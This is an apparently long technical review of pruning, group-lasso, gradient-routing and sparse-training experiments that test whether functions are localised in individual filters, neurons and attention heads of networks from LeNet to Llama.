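R = Σ_g √|g| √(Σ_i θ_i²)

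The amounts subtracted from the two filters are now in the ratio 24 to 5, the same as their lengths, so both lose the same fraction. In the last row of the table, the factor of √2 would raise the threshold to 1.41, above the group's length of 1.13, so the group would become zero too.

Standard training software rarely brings a group of weights exactly to zero, because it takes steps along the slope and can overshoot. For example, a group of length 0.0004 that moves 0.001 towards zero ends up 0.0006 beyond it. Scardapane and colleagues therefore need a final cut-off, and Bui, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *ℓ0 Regularized Structured Sparsity Convolutional Neural Networks*, set a neuron's weights to zero when the normalised sum of their absolute values is below 0.00001. The shrinkage step needs no cut-off. Without that step, the number of filters counted as removed depends partly on the cut-off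 the researcher chooses.

### Removing filters and channels from LeNet and AlexNet

Wen, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Structured Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, penalised two kinds of weight group in each convolutional layer. A filter-wise group contains all the weights of one filter. A channel-wise group contains all the layer's weights that apply to one input channel. Each weight belongs to one group of each kind. A layer with 64 input channels and 128 filters of size 3×3 has 128 filter-wise groups of 576 weights and 64 channel-wise groups of 1,152. They combined the two penalties because setting a filter and its bias to zero also leaves the next layer's kernels for that channel with only zeros as input.

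Papers name these groupings differently. *Hierarchical Group Sparse Regularization for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Mitsuno, Miyao and Kurita, 2020) calls a grouping "filter-wise" when each group is a single kernel, and "neuron-wise" when each group is a whole filter in Wen and colleagues' sense. Unlike removing a filter, removing a single kernel can leave every channel in use.

Wen and colleagues first tried the penalties on LeNet, a small convolutional network for handwritten digits:

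| Training | Filters left in layer 1 | Filters left in layer 2 | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No group penalty | 20 | 50 | 0.9% |
| Group penalty | 5 | 19 | 0.8% |
| Stronger group penalty | 3 | 12 | 1.0% |

Even these small counts can include filters the network doesn't use. In the middle row, Wen and colleagues report that the second layer read only four channels, so one of the five surviving filters in the first layer had no effect on the output. They also tried grouping the weights by position within the filters, to learn smaller filter shapes. That version needed only one first-layer filter to reach the same 1.0% error as the network with three. The number of surviving filters evidently depends on the grouping as well as the task.

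In a fully connected network for the same digits, the penalty reduced the two hidden layers from 500 and 300 neurons to 294 and 166, while the error fell from 1.43% to 1.34%. It also disconnected 40% of the input pixels, mostly near the edge of the image, which makes sense because people seldom write there.

AlexNet lost fewer whole filters. Penalties on filters and on positions within them removed about 9%, 13%, 41% and 47% of the filters from the first four convolutional layers and none from the fifth. The error on ImageNet was 44.7%, compared with 42.6% for the original network. The method was meant to increase speed, and the convolutional layers ran on average 5.1 times faster on an ordinary processor, compared with 3.0 times for ordinary lasso at about the same error.

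All these experiments penalised filters while training on the whole task, so the remaining filters help with digits or photographs in general. A researcher looking for one capability would train only on examples of it, as Michaud and colleagues have done with small networks and a Llama language model.

### The penalty alters the network under study

Wen and colleagues started from a trained network's weights but ended with a different network. LeNet's first-layer filters originally looked random and blurry, but those that survived became smooth detectors of pen strokes. In AlexNet, the researchers also removed the empty groups and then retrained without the penalty to regain accuracy, so the surviving filters had two further rounds of training in which they could learn something new. Hamblin and colleagues rule out such changes by either keeping each original weight or setting it to zero.

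Group lasso can show that a small set of filters can do a task after suitable training, but not that the original network used those filters for it. The surviving filters are still a useful hypothesis about which ones the original network used, provided that training started from the original weights, so that filter 12 in the new network descends from filter 12 in the old one. The researcher can then test whether these filters are sufficient and necessary for the task in the original network.

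The share of a network that survives is also a poor measure of how much of it a task needs. Mitsuno and colleagues trained small networks with a group lasso, choosing its strength by searching over several values. The penalty set only 1.8% of the weights to zero on handwritten digits, no more than weight decay did, but 68.7% on pictures of clothing, even though the clothing task was harder (89.5% accuracy, against 99.2% on digits).

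### Which of two similar filters survives

Suppose two filters produce identical channels, and the next layer needs a total weight of 2 on that signal. If the penalty covers only the next layer's weights, it is 2 whether the weights are split into 1 and 1 or into 2 and 0. But if the first filter's channel is 1% stronger, using it alone requires a weight of only 1.98. This gives the smallest penalty, so training removes the second filter. A 1% difference, which could easily come from the random starting values, therefore determines which filter appears to contain the function. Weight decay on the same weights would have kept both filters at nearly equal strength, because 1² + 1² is less than 2² + 0².

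Penalising a unit's incoming and outgoing weights together, as Wen and colleagues do with filters and channels, pushes training harder towards using a single unit. A ReLU unit's influence is the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weight vectors, while the penalty is the sum of those lengths. For one unit with an influence of 4, the penalty is smallest when both lengths are 2, for a total of 4. If two units have an influence of 2 each, the smallest total is about 5.66, with all four lengths about 1.41. Moving a shared function into one unit therefore lowers the penalty, so if the function looks localised after training, the penalty may be the reason.

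This is a serious problem for localisation but harmless for compression, where either filter is good enough. As with the order of pruning, the remedy is to repeat the process, varying the random order of the data, and compare which filters remain. Even a filter that remains every time may have shared its function with a near-duplicate in the original network.

### When a filter's length is misleading

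Rescaling already made weight size an unreliable guide for pruning, and it is a bigger problem here because training can reduce the penalty by rescaling weights. Suppose a ReLU unit's incoming weights have length 5 and its outgoing weights have length 2. Dividing the incoming weights and the bias by 100 and multiplying the outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's output unchanged. If the penalty covers only the incoming weights, the unit's contribution to it falls from 5 to 0.05. A cut-off of 0.1 would then remove the unit, even though its effect on the output is the same as before.

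If both sides are penalised, making one tiny and the other huge no longer lowers the penalty, because the sum of the two lengths is smallest when they are equal, at about 3.16 each in this example.

A separate problem is that batch normalisation can let a penalty keep shrinking a filter without changing what the network computes. Batch normalisation subtracts a channel's average over a batch of images, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. If a channel takes the values 2, 4 and 6, the normalised values are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. If the filter's weights shrink to a tenth of their size, the channel takes the values 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, but the normalised values are the same. The network's output changes only when the filter is so small that the tiny constant software adds to avoid dividing by zero starts to matter.

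In such a layer, a filter's length is almost useless for judging its influence. Penalising the learned scale is more sensible, but if a ReLU sits between this layer and the next, the network can still shrink the scale and shift and enlarge the next layer's weights to compensate. Deleting a filter and measuring the damage avoids these problems, because the result depends on what the network computes and not on how it divides the scale between layers.

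### What the consistency theorem covers

A theorem about the *adaptive* group lasso appears at first to address some of these concerns. This method trains twice. The first run gives a rough length for each group, and the second multiplies the group's penalty by 1/length^γ, using that length, so it penalises short groups far more heavily than long ones. With γ = 2, a group of length 2 gets a factor of 0.25, and a group of length 0.05 gets a factor of 400.

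Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent feature selection for neural networks via Adaptive Group Lasso*, proved that this procedure is *selection-consistent* for a network with one hidden layer, a tanh nonlinearity and a single output. This means that the probability of selecting exactly the right groups approaches 1 as the training data grows. A few months later, Dinh and Ho (2020), in *Consistent Feature Selection for Analytic Deep Neural Networks*, extended the result to deep networks, including convolutional ones, whose nonlinearities are analytic, a strong form of smoothness. The result does not cover ReLU, which is not analytic because it has a corner at zero.

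In both papers, each group contains the first-layer weights applied to one input variable, and the penalty covers no later layer. The theorem is about identifying which inputs matter for a prediction, such as which genes affect disease risk. It also assumes that a network of the chosen design generated the data, apart from random noise, and that no input is perfectly predictable from the others.

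The proof does not carry over to hidden filters because there is no single correct set of hidden units to select. Inputs do have such a set, because if the true function depends on input 7, every network that computes it must have some nonzero weight on input 7. But if a layer has three hidden units and needs only two, any two will do, and the three resulting networks compute the same function. Dinh and Ho observe that selection is ill-defined when two sets of weights compute the same function from different inputs. For hidden units this is the normal case, since swapping two units along with all their connections never changes the output.

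The plain group lasso also did poorly in their simulations, even at selecting inputs. They generated 100 datasets in which 10 of 50 inputs mattered, and trained a network with three hidden layers on each. The adaptive version found exactly the right inputs 63 times, and the plain version never did. In all but one run, which failed completely, the plain version kept all ten relevant inputs but also at least one irrelevant one. When the adaptive version made errors, it mostly dropped relevant inputs. So a group's survival under the plain penalty is weak evidence that it matters, even in a setting much easier than a hidden layer.

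### Choosing the location in advance

With group lasso, training determines where in the network a function is located. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method, also called gradient routing, that lets the experimenter choose the location. Training normally sends an error signal backwards through the whole network and uses it to adjust every weight. Gradient routing multiplies that signal by a mask that depends on the training example. If a unit's mask is 1, it passes the signal back to the weights that feed it, and if the mask is 0, it blocks the signal. The forward calculation stays the same, so every unit still contributes to every output, but only the chosen units learn from the chosen examples.

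Cloud and colleagues tested this on an autoencoder that compresses an image of a digit into 32 numbers and then redraws it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to the first 16 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other 16, with an ordinary lasso penalty on all 32 to encourage specialisation. They then trained a separate decoder on the second half alone, without letting this affect the encoding. This decoder could redraw 5 to 9, but produced nearly the same image for any digit from 0 to 4. This is a stricter test than deleting the first half and checking whether the original decoder fails, because the new decoder could learn to use any information about 0 to 4 that remained in the second half.

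One of their side results is more informative about ordinary training. An autoencoder trained on only five of the digits reconstructed the other five with low error. Its encoding must have consisted largely of features that all digits share, such as strokes and curves, so the digits 0 to 4 probably had no separate place in the encoding until the researchers created one.

Routing can also localise more than the experimenter intends. In a language model with 303 million parameters, Cloud and colleagues routed a single word, "California", to one coordinate of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. After training, they could make the model write about California by adding a number to that coordinate. But the words most closely aligned with it also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed. They call this *absorption* (unrelated to the autoencoder failure of the same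 name).

Absorption helps remove a harmful capability when labels are incomplete, because unlabelled examples of the same kind tend to end up in the same place as the labelled ones. It is less helpful for localisation, since deleting the coordinate would presumably affect other states and cities too.

Cloud and colleagues add extra neurons to a model, train it from scratch while steering what it learns from unwanted material into those neurons, and then delete them. They tried this on children's stories, treating any story that mentioned trees, forests or woodlands as unwanted. They report that when only some of those stories were labelled, the method worked better than every alternative they tested, including retraining without the labelled stories. Deleting the neurons somewhat damaged the rest of the model, but a few steps of further training repaired it. The larger drawback is that somebody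 has to decide before training what to isolate.

Ablation is very informative in a routed network because the experimenter knows what the deleted part should contain. It gives no information about where the same capability is located in an ordinary network. But a routed network could be used to test localisation methods, by checking whether they find the capability where it was meant to be.

### Training a network to work with most units off

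Ferrao, Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, built ablation into training without assigning functions to particular units. They added gates that score a model's neurons and attention units for each input and leave only the *k* highest-scoring ones on. Training runs the model both with and without these ablations and minimises the sum of the two losses. Choosing the top *k* has no useful gradient, so the backward pass uses a smooth approximation. After training, the researchers discard the gates and run the model as an ordinary transformer with every unit on.

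To measure localisation, they used an automatic search that removes connections with little effect on a task from between a model's components. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Fewer remaining connections mean a smaller circuit. They also measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A normally trained model had 79 connections left and a perplexity of 5.73. With "local" gates, each layer chooses its own active units, and with "global" gates, a first pass through the whole model chooses them for every layer.

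| Units left on (*k*) | Connections, local gates | Perplexity, local gates | Connections, global gates | Perplexity, global gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 36 | 6.47 | 70 | 6.97 |
| 4 | 30 | 6.58 | 41 | 6.73 |
| 2 | 54 | 6.55 | 30 | 6.66 |
| 1 | 36 | 6.58 | 38 | 6.49 |

All eight models had smaller circuits than the normal one, but the number of connections did not fall steadily with *k*, so some of the variation may be noise. All eight were also worse language models, with perplexity 13% to 22% higher. (Ferrao and colleagues put the maximum at 20%, but their figures give 21.6%.) The search used the same threshold for every model, so a model could appear to have a smaller circuit just because it did the task less well and each connection had a smaller effect. The models had only about three million parameters and learned from simple children's stories, and Ferrao and colleagues say they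 don't know how the method scales.

The average size of the weights, on the measure Ferrao and colleagues used, rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76, whereas a lasso penalty would have pushed it down. If the smaller circuits are real, a network can become more localised without having smaller or fewer weights, which is another reason not to treat the number of zeros as a measure of localisation.

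These models differ from ordinary ones by design, so a 30-connection circuit in one is no evidence that an ordinary model has a similar circuit among its 79 connections.

### Weight-sparse transformers and a bridge to ordinary models

Gao and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models with most of the weights forced to zero. This sparsity is unstructured, so it need not remove whole units, but a unit with only a few connections is much easier to understand than one connected to everything.

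They then pruned each model to the smallest circuit that could perform a simple task, and did the same for *dense* models, in which training leaves nearly all the weights nonzero. On average, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller. Gao and colleagues had matched the models on overall prediction loss, so a difference in general ability should not explain this gap. To test whether a circuit was necessary, they ablated its units and left everything else intact, and the model then did very badly at the task. Neither result shows that the circuits are specific to the task.

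Dense models lack much of what makes these circuits readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a method for explaining single weights and applies it to two weight-sparse transformers, a dense counterpart of one of them, and Pythia-70M. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the study's checks, but this was not true of the dense models. However, the study describes the sparse models as keeping only "some language modeling capability".

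The factor of 16 shows that, at similar performance, ordinary training spreads the same simple behaviours over far more parts of a dense model than a transformer needs. Failing to find a small circuit in a dense model is therefore not evidence that the behaviour is complicated. If a sparse model does have a small circuit for the behaviour, that doesn't mean the dense model contains a hidden copy of it.

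Gao and colleagues connect a sparse model to an existing dense one by training the sparse model together with *bridges*, linear maps that convert each model's activations into the other's at each stage. They train the combined system to predict text well even when some layers come from the dense model and some from the sparse one. A researcher can then change one unit in the sparse model, carry the change across the bridge and see whether the dense model's behaviour changes as expected.

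This is the only method here that allows an experiment on the ordinary dense model. It usually won't identify a single unit there, because a linear map turns a change in one sparse unit into a change along a direction in the dense model, generally spread over many units. The bridge could also be accurate on average text but fail on the behaviour under study, since two models can agree on nearly every prediction and still compute a particular one differently. The experiment on the dense model therefore needs the usual controls, such as a change of the same size in a random direction and a check on unrelated tasks.

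## Experiments on small networks whose sub-tasks are known

When deleting one filter lowers accuracy on two classes of photograph, it can be hard to tell whether the network mixes two unrelated functions in that filter or the photographs have something in common that nobody has noticed. An experimenter who designs the task can rule out the second explanation by choosing sub-tasks that have nothing in common. If the same units still serve both sub-tasks, the sharing comes from the network and how it learned.

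### A task made of parities

Michaud and colleagues built such a task from parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a set are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each input consists of *control bits* followed by *task bits*. Each control bit belongs to one subtask, and each subtask has its own separate set of task bits. If one control bit is on, the correct answer is the parity of that subtask's task bits. If several are on, the answer is the parity of all their subtasks' task bits combined.

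Suppose there are three subtasks with three task bits each, and the task bits are 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 1 1. Subtask 0 uses the second, fifth and ninth bits, subtask 1 uses the first, fourth and sixth, and subtask 2 uses the third, seventh and eighth. The correct answer then depends on the control bits:

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
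| 0 1 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 0 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 1 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 1 1 | all nine | 6 | 0 |

The last row is the composite subtask {0,1,2}. A network could compute its answer as the parity of the three smaller parities, which are 1, 1 and 0, giving 0.

A network can't compute parity by a shortcut, because flipping any relevant bit flips the answer, and a network that reads only two of a subtask's three bits does no better than guessing. Composite parities are also very hard to learn from scratch. In a version with four subtasks of four bits each, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the composite subtask when training also included the four simple ones. When training included only the composite subtask, none of the 40 had learned it after two billion examples. So if a damaged network regains a composite subtask after brief training, it probably kept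 part of the old mechanism.

The experimenter knows which functions the network must compute, but not how it computes them. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first hidden layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. This cannot be the only method, because 19 of 40 networks with a single hidden layer also learned the composite subtask, though more slowly.

### Pruning for one half of the task

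For the pruning test, Michaud and colleagues arranged six three-bit subtasks in two "skill trees". One tree contained subtasks 0, 1 and 2 and their composite {0,1,2}. The other contained 3, 4 and 5 and their composite {3,4,5}. The trees shared no control bits or task bits, so a network could in principle handle them with two separate sets of neurons. An experimenter could then delete one set without harming performance on the other tree.

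The researchers trained networks with two hidden layers on both trees and tried to keep {0,1,2} while removing {3,4,5}. They ranked the hidden neurons by the absolute value of their ablation scores on 2,000 examples of {0,1,2} and removed them, starting with the lowest. Because they took absolute values, a neuron that slightly interfered with {0,1,2} could score as highly as one that slightly helped.

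Accuracy on {0,1,2} fell quickly as Michaud and colleagues removed neurons. At heavier levels of pruning, they could restore it with 1,000 more training steps on {0,1,2}, each with 5,000 examples. They argue that 1,000 steps on composite examples are too few to learn the subtask from scratch, so the remaining neurons must have preserved some of the mechanism.

Michaud and colleagues pruned each network as heavily as they could while still being able to bring {0,1,2} back to 98% accuracy. In many of these networks, a little further training also restored some performance on {3,4,5}, the other tree. Part of an unrelated function therefore remained even after they had removed every neuron that, by their ranking, {0,1,2} did not need.

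Michaud and colleagues tried five random seeds at each of five widths, and the resulting networks varied widely. In some, heavy pruning for {0,1,2} removed {3,4,5} so thoroughly that further training did not restore it, while in others the two remained entangled. All the networks learned the same task, so the task alone does not determine whether deleting neurons can separate two functions. Meyes and colleagues' digit networks had varied in a similar way.

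Poor ranking could also explain some of the entanglement. If the pruner removes both of two interchangeable neurons, as in the wheel example, it has to stop sooner, which may leave many neurons that serve only {3,4,5}. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated method might separate the trees better. One possibility is to prune and retrain repeatedly, which *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) describes as a way to uncover subnetworks with compositional structure.

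The scores of individual neurons are better evidence of sharing, because they come from the intact network and don't depend on the order of removal. Some neurons scored highly on most subtasks, including subtasks from both trees. Michaud and colleagues point out that ordinary training does not favour using separate neurons for the two trees.

### Ten thousand steps with a group lasso

Michaud and colleagues then tried to create that incentive. They continued training the networks on {0,1,2} alone for 10,000 steps, with 2,000 examples per step, while applying a group-lasso penalty of strength λ = 0.001 to the neurons. They then scored and pruned the neurons as before. They could now remove more neurons without losing {0,1,2}, and they could not recover {3,4,5} at any level of pruning.

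The experiment does not show how much the penalty contributed to separating the two functions. While the penalty was applied, the networks also trained on 20 million examples that did not include {3,4,5}, and neural networks often lose skills that they stop training on. Michaud and colleagues do not report a control run with the same further training and no penalty.

There is some reason to think the penalty mattered. In every example of {0,1,2}, control bits 3, 4 and 5 are off. The gradient of the loss with respect to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input the weight multiplies, so it is zero for the weights on these three bits. Further training without a penalty or weight decay would leave those weights unchanged, whereas the group lasso shrinks them along with the rest of each neuron's weights. Even without the penalty, however, further training would change other weights that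 {3,4,5} depends on, such as those that read its nine task bits. During this phase those bits are only noise, so the network does better on {0,1,2} if it ignores them.

The missing control would be easy to run. If {3,4,5} came back after 10,000 steps without the penalty but not after 10,000 steps with it, that would be good evidence that the penalty caused the difference.

### Small networks for even digits

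Michaud and colleagues also tried to make narrow networks for a more natural task, recognising the even digits in a standard set of handwritten ones. They started with a network that had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and recognised all ten digits with 98.7% accuracy. They then compared four ways of producing a smaller network that reached 97% on the even digits:

- training a small network from scratch
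- *distillation*, in which a small network learns to imitate the large one's outputs
- pruning the large network during training with a group lasso, then removing the penalty and training further
- pruning the large network by attribution score, then training further

Each method was measured by how many training examples it needed to reach 97% accuracy with a given number of hidden neurons, averaged over ten runs. Both pruning methods gave better trade-offs between network size and training data than distillation or training from scratch, especially for larger networks. Aggressive pruning could reliably reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons, while distillation and training from scratch could not. The group lasso was very sensitive to its settings. Pruning quickly, accepting a large drop in accuracy and then recovering the lost accuracy often worked best.

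Pruning left fewer than 25 of the original 2,400 neurons to handle the even digits, but these neurons had further training after most of the network was gone, so some of what they do may be new. Michaud and colleagues also did not test the pruned networks on odd digits, which they list as a limitation. The surviving neurons may respond to strokes and curves that all ten digits share, like the features in the autoencoder that Cloud and colleagues trained on only five digits. The experiment shows that a large trained network is a good starting point for building a small one, but it gives little evidence about where the large network recognised even digits.

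### One algorithm, two training rules

In the parity networks, the random seed affected how far two functions overlapped. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) studied a single function and changed the *learning rule*, the procedure that adjusts the weights in response to errors. Their networks learned addition modulo 31, in which 31 is subtracted from any sum of 31 or more, so 20 + 15 gives 4.

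This task is useful because researchers already know an algorithm that networks learn for it. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. For inputs *a* and *b*, it scores each possible answer *c* by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 31)

for several whole numbers *k*, called frequencies. When *c* is correct, a + b − c is either 0 or 31, so every cosine equals 1 and the score is as high as it can be.

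The networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. They fitted the training examples within about 100 passes through the data but took more than a thousand to get new sums right, a delay known as *grokking*. The standard learning rule used Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. The rule also added weight decay to the gradient before this division.

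Sager and colleagues compared this with a version that first rescaled the gradients in the first hidden layer. It set the gradient for each neuron's incoming weights to the layer's average length without changing its direction.

For example, suppose weight decay acts on two neurons with a strength of 0.001, and their gradients have lengths of 0.01 and 0.0001. The gradient is ten times as strong as the decay for the first neuron and a tenth as strong for the second. Adam makes both updates a similar size, so the second neuron takes full-sized steps that mostly shrink its weights. If both gradients instead have the average length, 0.00505, each is about five times as strong as the decay, and both neurons stay in use.

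Sager and colleagues confirmed this explanation with two controls. Adjusting only each neuron's weight decay had the same effect as equalising the gradients. When they equalised the gradients but adjusted the decay to keep the original ratio of gradient to decay, the effect disappeared.

### Counting effective neurons

To measure how widely a function is spread, Sager and colleagues calculated a *participation ratio*. If aⱼ is the length of neuron *j*'s outgoing weight vector and the layer has *n* neurons, the ratio is

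PR = (Σ aⱼ)² / (n Σ aⱼ²)

Multiplying it by *n* gives an effective number of neurons. Here is how it works for a layer of four:

| Lengths of outgoing weights | (Σ aⱼ)² | n Σ aⱼ² | Participation ratio | Effective neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 36 | 48 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 2, 2, 0, 0 | 16 | 32 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 16 | 64 | 0.25 | 1 |

In the second row, all four neurons have outgoing weights, but one has much more influence than the others, so the effective number is not a literal count.

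The first hidden layer had about 154 effective neurons out of 256 with the standard rule, and about 254 with equalised gradients. Under the standard rule, around 84 neurons were nearly unused, with outgoing weight vectors less than a tenth as long as the layer's average, while the equalised networks had no such neurons. The effective number varied by only about six neurons between standard networks with different random seeds.

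The length of a ReLU neuron's weights can be misleading, so Sager and colleagues also deleted each neuron, measured the average change in the correct answer's score, and calculated a participation ratio from those changes. This gave about 108 effective neurons under the standard rule and 205 with equalised gradients, so the difference is not an artefact of measuring weight length.

The two kinds of network also differed in their accuracy on new sums, which was 99.8% with the standard rule and 97.6% with equalised gradients. The equalised networks used more frequencies as well. When Sager and colleagues kept only the eight strongest of the 15, accuracy was 97% in the standard networks and 86% in the equalised ones. They also fitted the cosine formula to each kind of network's scores, and in both cases the fitted formula alone gave the right answer to every new sum. But the formula accounted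 for only 57% of the variation in the standard networks' scores and 42% in the equalised networks'. It is fair to say that the two kinds of network use the same algorithm, though not in every detail.

In an even more direct test, Sager and colleagues took standard networks that had already learned to add and continued training them with equalised gradients. Within 300 passes, the participation ratio rose from 0.60 to above 0.95, meaning that the effective number of neurons increased by more than half. The networks still added almost as well as before, with accuracy on new sums staying above 98%.

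### Opposite verdicts from two kinds of deletion

Sager and colleagues deleted neurons from the first hidden layer in several orders, without retraining. This table gives the average accuracy on new sums as the deleted share rises from 0% to 80%:

| Order of deletion | Standard rule | Equalised gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.5% | 77.6% |
| Longest outgoing weights first | 34.0% | 58.5% |
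| Shortest outgoing weights first | 94.9% | 71.8% |

Random deletion makes the equalised networks look more robust than the standard ones. Each of their neurons contributes only a little, so losing a few does limited damage. The standard networks depend more heavily on some neurons, and random deletion sometimes removes those.

Pruning the neurons with the shortest outgoing weights first reverses the ranking. The standard networks stayed above 90% accuracy until they had lost about 62% of the layer, compared with 20% for the equalised networks. In a standard network, this order first removes the neurons that the network barely uses. In the equalised networks, it did worse than random deletion, presumably because the outgoing weights are so similar in length that length is almost no guide to which neurons to keep.

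The standard networks are less robust to damage that doesn't favour unused neurons, but testing only smallest-first pruning would make them seem much more robust.

The unused neurons also affect retraining. When Sager and colleagues trained the networks to subtract instead, the standard ones reached 90% accuracy after about 640 passes and the equalised ones after 1,540. In a separate comparison, removing the nearly unused neurons from standard networks raised the number of passes needed from 652 to 1,204. Fast learning after an intervention can therefore reflect spare neurons as well as leftover knowledge. This matters less for heavily pruned networks like those in the parity experiment, since pruning tends to remove spare neurons first.

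### What the number of surviving neurons measures

Training still has an influence even with a better pruning method. Sager and colleagues also tried strictly greedy pruning, which tests all the remaining neurons before each removal, on networks with 2,048 neurons per hidden layer. They stopped just before accuracy on new sums fell below 95%. A third version of the network gave each neuron in the first hidden layer an extra trainable multiplier, or *gain*, which weight decay also shrank.

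| Training | Neurons left, testing before each removal | Range over five seeds | Neurons left, shortest weights first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalised gradients | 171 | 138 to 229 | 1,692 |
| Standard rule | 73 | 33 to 98 | 143 |
| Standard rule with decayed gains | 18 | 14 to 22 | 18 |

The figures of 18, 73 and 171 neurons are reasonable estimates of how small each network's first hidden layer could be, but they are not properties of modular addition. A researcher who had only one of these networks might wrongly report its figure as the number of neurons the task needs. Even among networks with the standard rule, the largest surviving set was about three times the size of the smallest. Differences in accuracy before pruning don't explain the gap between the first two rows, because both kinds of network started at 99.8%.

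The participation ratio does not predict these numbers reliably either. In networks of width 256, Sager and colleagues also tried AdamW, a version of Adam that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. These networks had about 238 effective neurons but could be pruned to 77 on average. The standard networks had far fewer effective neurons, yet pruning left almost the same number, 70. A layer can spread a function evenly over its neurons and still perform it after most of them are removed. The participation ratio measures how evenly the neurons contribute in the intact network, not how few of them would be sufficient after pruning.

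This makes it risky to compare the sizes of pruned circuits between networks trained differently. A smaller circuit may mean that one network has a simpler way of doing the task, or only that weight decay eliminated more of its neurons. It is safer to compare two functions within the same network, since they share a learning rule. Even then, a function that came up rarely in training might have produced weaker gradients, and weight decay might have left it with fewer neurons. Sager and colleagues did not test this.

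### How far the results carry over

The parity networks are a counterexample to the assumption that unrelated functions always occupy separate neurons, and the addition networks are a counterexample to the assumption that a function determines how many neurons it uses. Neither result shows how often these assumptions fail in larger networks, and Michaud and colleagues call the parity task "fairly contrived".

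Sager and colleagues tried their intervention in several other settings, with mixed results. It had the largest effect when a layer had many more neurons than the task required. Addition networks with a width of 32 had 30 effective neurons under the standard rule and 31 with equalised gradients. At a width of 2,048, they had 332 and 2,046 respectively.

| Task and network | Participation ratio, standard rule | Participation ratio, equalised gradients |
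|---|---|---|
| Parity of three bits out of 20 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Modular addition, small transformer with a very wide layer | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| Modular addition, small transformer of ordinary width | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Equalising the gradients made no difference in the last two rows, because ordinary training had already spread the computation over nearly all the neurons. The modular addition networks were the only networks in which Sager and colleagues checked that the algorithm stayed the same, so the two learning rules might have produced different solutions in the parity networks.

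They also trained language models with about 30 million parameters on simple children's stories. With Adam and the standard form of weight decay, 24% of the neurons in the fully connected layers were nearly unused. Adjusting the decay for each neuron reduced this to 1.3%, and with AdamW it was 0.9%. The mechanism therefore operates in language models, but it may have little effect on those trained with AdamW, a common choice. These experiments counted neurons that were nearly unused on text in general and did not prune the models for a particular capability.

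The entanglement of unrelated functions may generalise better to larger networks. When Michaud and colleagues pruned a Llama language model for Python code, their attribution scores did not identify a separate set of Python neurons.

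## Removing neurons and attention heads from language models

Transformers have no filters, but ablation experiments can remove attention heads or MLP neurons instead. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is the fully connected network that follows attention in each layer. In a Llama model, each MLP neuron has two sets of incoming weights and one set of outgoing weights. Llama-3.2-1B represents each token (a word or piece of a word) with 2,048 numbers, so each set contains 2,048 weights and deleting one neuron removes 6,144.

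Some researchers also remove single dimensions of the residual stream, which deletes weights throughout the model. The stream has no privileged basis, so there is much less reason to expect a single dimension to have its own function.

According to Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026), in *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, two groups showed in 2019 that many attention heads can be pruned after training with little effect on overall performance. One group was Michel, Levy and Neubig, and the other was Voita and colleagues. In 2024, Pochinkov and Schoots proposed selective pruning, which ranks neurons by their importance for a chosen capability relative to their general importance. Suppose deleting neuron A raises the loss by 0.020 on both code and ordinary text, while deleting neuron B raises it by 0.010 on code and 0.001 on ordinary text. To remove the ability to write code, selective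 pruning would delete neuron B first, although neuron A matters more for code.

Two later studies scored units only on the capability of interest, and their results seem to conflict. One found that pruning at random worked as well as pruning by score, and the other found five attention heads that account for much of a model's ability to do maths.

### Pruning Llama for Python

Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B while trying to preserve its ability to predict the next token in Python files. They used attribution scores computed on 1,024 documents to estimate the importance of each MLP neuron and residual dimension, then removed the lowest-scoring ones. When they removed only neurons, the loss rose quickly even at low levels of pruning. Further training with a group lasso slowed this rise but made the unpruned model slightly worse. However, pruning without the lasso and then training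 briefly on Python seemed to be a more efficient way to get a small model.

In one comparison, they removed 50% of the neurons and 20% of the residual dimensions from two copies of the model, choosing them by score in one copy and at random in the other. The copy pruned by score performed better at first. After 5,365 steps of recovery training, it had returned to the original model's loss of about 1.3 nats, and the randomly pruned copy had reached 1.301. At a loss of 1.3 nats, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the correct next token is about 27%. The gap between the two copies changes this probability by only about 0.03 percentage points.

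Llama-3.2-1B has 131,072 MLP neurons. If a few thousand of them had contained most of the model's knowledge of Python, random pruning would have deleted about half of them. Recovery training would then have had to repair a large loss that the other copy had mostly avoided. Michaud and colleagues conclude that the relevant features do not seem to be localised in a set of "Python" neurons, at least not one that attribution scores can identify.

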